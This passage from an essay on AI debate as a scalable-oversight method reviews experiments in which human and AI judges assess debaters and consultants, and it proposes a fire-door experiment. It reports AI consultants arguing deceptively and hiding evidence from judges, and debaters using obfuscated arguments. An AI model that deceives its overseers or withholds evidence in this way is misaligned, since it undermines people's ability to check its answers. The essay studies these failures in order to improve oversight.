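Under these limits, a debater can't quote enough of a story to prove that something is missing from it. For example, quoting the whole story to show that a character never lies would take about 111 turns, so the judge would have to rely on the opponent's failure to quote a lie.

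In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, yet judges were less accurate in consultancies. The researchers suggest that in a debate, a claim becomes more believable when the opponent can't refute it, even if no quotation supports it. They didn't test this explanation separately.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters on questions from the same collection. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no transcript. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

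Khan and colleagues recognized that some answers are easier to defend than others. To compare debaters' skill fairly, they had each pair swap answers and averaged the results. This is a sensible way to rank debaters, but averaging removes the difference in burden between the two answers.

Longer debates didn't seem to make judges much more accurate. AI judges were no more accurate after six rounds than after one or two, and weaker judges became less accurate. Human judges' accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across a series of trials, one of which compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of more than 300. If honest debaters had lost mainly because they ran out of space, longer debates should have helped them more.

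In another variation, debaters could only show quotations, which made the debate similar to a feature debate. GPT-4 Turbo judged these debates more accurately than debates with both quotations and arguments. It did worst when debaters could make arguments but not quote. General claims matter most when the evidence is too long to show, and a few quotations could often settle these questions, so the result may not count against Kovařík and Carey's view that debaters need to make general claims.

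### Why did honest debaters lose?

Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, of which there were only about 25. In 46% of them (about 11 debates), the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round. A debate could have more than one of these problems.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The story often contained a passage that clearly proved the right answer or refuted the opponent, but the honest debater didn't use it. Some debaters used up space repeating quotations from earlier rounds. These losses don't show that the honest side had a heavier burden, because it often had a short proof available.

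A more relevant category is debates in which the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, which made up 26% of those that judges got wrong. From the totals that Khan and colleagues give, this is about 15 of roughly 490 debates. They classified only the debates that went wrong, so we can't tell how often judges erred when the right answer was hard to quote. The error rate would be about 31% if 10% of all the debates had such an answer, but only 6%, lower than the judges' average, if half of them did.

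Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences of context, so their debaters usually needed to combine evidence. But they didn't report how accuracy changed with the amount of evidence needed. They warn that their results may not apply to knowledge that comes from a very large number of examples, which a debater may not be able to justify briefly.

Michael and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in their debates, unlike in OpenAI's earlier debates about physics. Their debaters could quote from the story and answer the judge's questions, and the debate questions weren't chosen to be as tricky. So we can't infer from their result how often such arguments would succeed on harder questions.

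### Do judges notice missing evidence?

In a consultancy, the judge has no opposing debater to rely on. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong. The figure was 52% in Michael and colleagues' experiment. If a consultant shows no evidence for the other answer, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

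In feedback sessions, participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment discussed how a dishonest consultant could claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. Judges could respond by asking for passages that disproved the other answer, which made this excuse harder to use. They could also ask for random passages from parts the consultant hadn't quoted. This second method is an informal version of the random checks in Li and colleagues' protocol, and it has the same weakness when only one short passage matters.

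When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the false answer and 74% when it defended the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, but that if they didn't catch one, they could never be sure it was honest. "Everything this consultant has told me is true" is itself a conjunction, and one exposed lie refutes it. However, the experiment included only 76 of these consultancies, so the gap amounts to about five cases. With human consultants, judges were right less often when the consultant defended the false answer, and dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

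None of these results shows whether debate judges correctly interpret an opponent's silence. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could default to a cautious rule like the one Bowman described, and treat a failure to refute a claim as evidence for it only as they learn how skilled the debaters are.

AI judges may also make it harder to give the two sides different budgets. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favored debaters who wrote longer arguments. If the designer gives one side ten turns because its proof has ten parts, a judge with this bias may favor that side just for writing more. Khan and colleagues limited the bias with strict word limits, but equal limits would prevent the designer from giving one side more room.

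### Debates without a hidden text

In the story debates, the debaters have read something the judge hasn't. More recent experiments often remove this advantage and rely on debaters being more capable than the judge. Carro and colleagues describe the results as mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly for the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

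Coding would be a good place to look for the imbalance, since "this code has no bug" is a conjunction. A judge might reject correct programs more often than it accepts faulty ones, or the reverse if the critic rarely finds the bug. Overall accuracy on coding tasks doesn't show which error is more common.

Carro and colleagues' experiment, from October 2026, included 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In the basic version, people's accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Accuracy among people who questioned a single consultant went from 51% to 49%, a change too small to be meaningful.

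Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from either a true or a false view of the topic, which is relevant to conjunctions because judgments about them depend heavily on the judge's prior. When starting from a false view, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. However, Carro and colleagues told the judges both to hold the view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason to. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled this conflict.

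The topics may also have made the honest side's job easier. In one of the paper's examples, the true position is that supersonic passenger aircraft once flew commercially, and the false position is that they never existed. An honest debater can support the true position by naming one aircraft, while the dishonest debater has to defend a claim of absence. If many of the topics have this form, the experiment mostly tests cases where the truth is easier to prove. Carro and colleagues also say that their questions were hard because they required specialist knowledge, not many steps of reasoning.

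Letting several people vote after a debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, or from 46% to 65% when more confident judges' votes counted more. Voting can make up for one judge's inattention, but it can't supply evidence that neither debater had time to present.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using human judges with either mainstream or skeptical views. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Like Carro and colleagues' results, this suggests that an opponent helps human judges, but it doesn't show whether the opponent helps them more with false claims than with true ones.

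### An experiment that would measure the imbalance

None of these experiments varied the number of things the honest side had to show while keeping everything else the same. Michael and colleagues recommend that future experiments use questions for which a complete argument would be too long to fit in the debate. An experiment on conjunctions could also control the exact length of the complete argument.

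The debaters could read an invented inspection report on a building with 30 fire doors, so that an AI judge couldn't know the answer from its training. The claims would be that the first 1, 3, 10 or 30 doors are all unlocked. For each claim, the experimenter would write one version of the report in which the claim is true and another that differs only in listing one of the doors it covers as locked. The judge would know that each version is equally likely. Long conjunctions would then be true as often as short ones, so a judge couldn't do well just by doubting every long claim.

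Each side could quote three entries, and both would have the same word limit. The "yes" side would have to quote entries in a random order, so that it couldn't avoid a locked door. Suppose all the doors are in fact unlocked, and that an opponent finds a locked door 90% of the time when there is one. After the "yes" side has quoted its entries and the opponent has found nothing to object to, the judge's belief should be as follows:

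| Doors in the claim | Judge who counts only the quoted entries | Judge who also counts the opponent's silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 93% |
| 30 | 53% | 92% |

The experimenter should record these probabilities as well as the judge's verdict. A judge who is 53% sure would still answer "yes", so counting right and wrong verdicts wouldn't reveal the judge's doubt. One option is to count an error whenever the judge gives the right answer a probability below 75%.

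Half of the debates would allow challenges, in which the opponent names a door and the judge reads its entry. The entries shouldn't make locked doors too easy to find, or the opponent would find them all and the experiment couldn't show how challenges work when opponents miss some. For example, the inspector might write only that he had to borrow a key.

Experimenters also need to vary the order of speakers. An earlier paper by Carro and others, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that when AI debaters take turns, the second speaker has an advantage. Each model should also argue both sides equally often, but experimenters should report results for true and false claims separately instead of averaging them.

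The experimenter could test whether judges interpret silence correctly by showing two groups the same transcript, in which the opponent doesn't mention any locked door. The experimenter would tell one group that the opponent had read the whole report, and the other that the opponent had read only the first page. The first group should be more confident that all the doors are unlocked. If both groups are equally confident, the judges are ignoring what the opponent knew.

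The main experiment has 16 conditions, which combine four claim lengths, two versions of the report, and debates with and without challenges. About 200 judgments per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 20% one. That comes to 3,200 judgments, about half as many as Khan and colleagues collected from people.

If human and AI judges behave like the naive judge in feature debate, then without challenges they should make more errors on true claims as the number of doors grows, while errors on false claims stay rare. Allowing challenges should then remove most of the errors on true claims. If allowing challenges instead leads to more errors on false claims as the number of doors grows, the opponent is failing to find the locked door, and the rule has shifted the burden of proof to a side that can't meet it.
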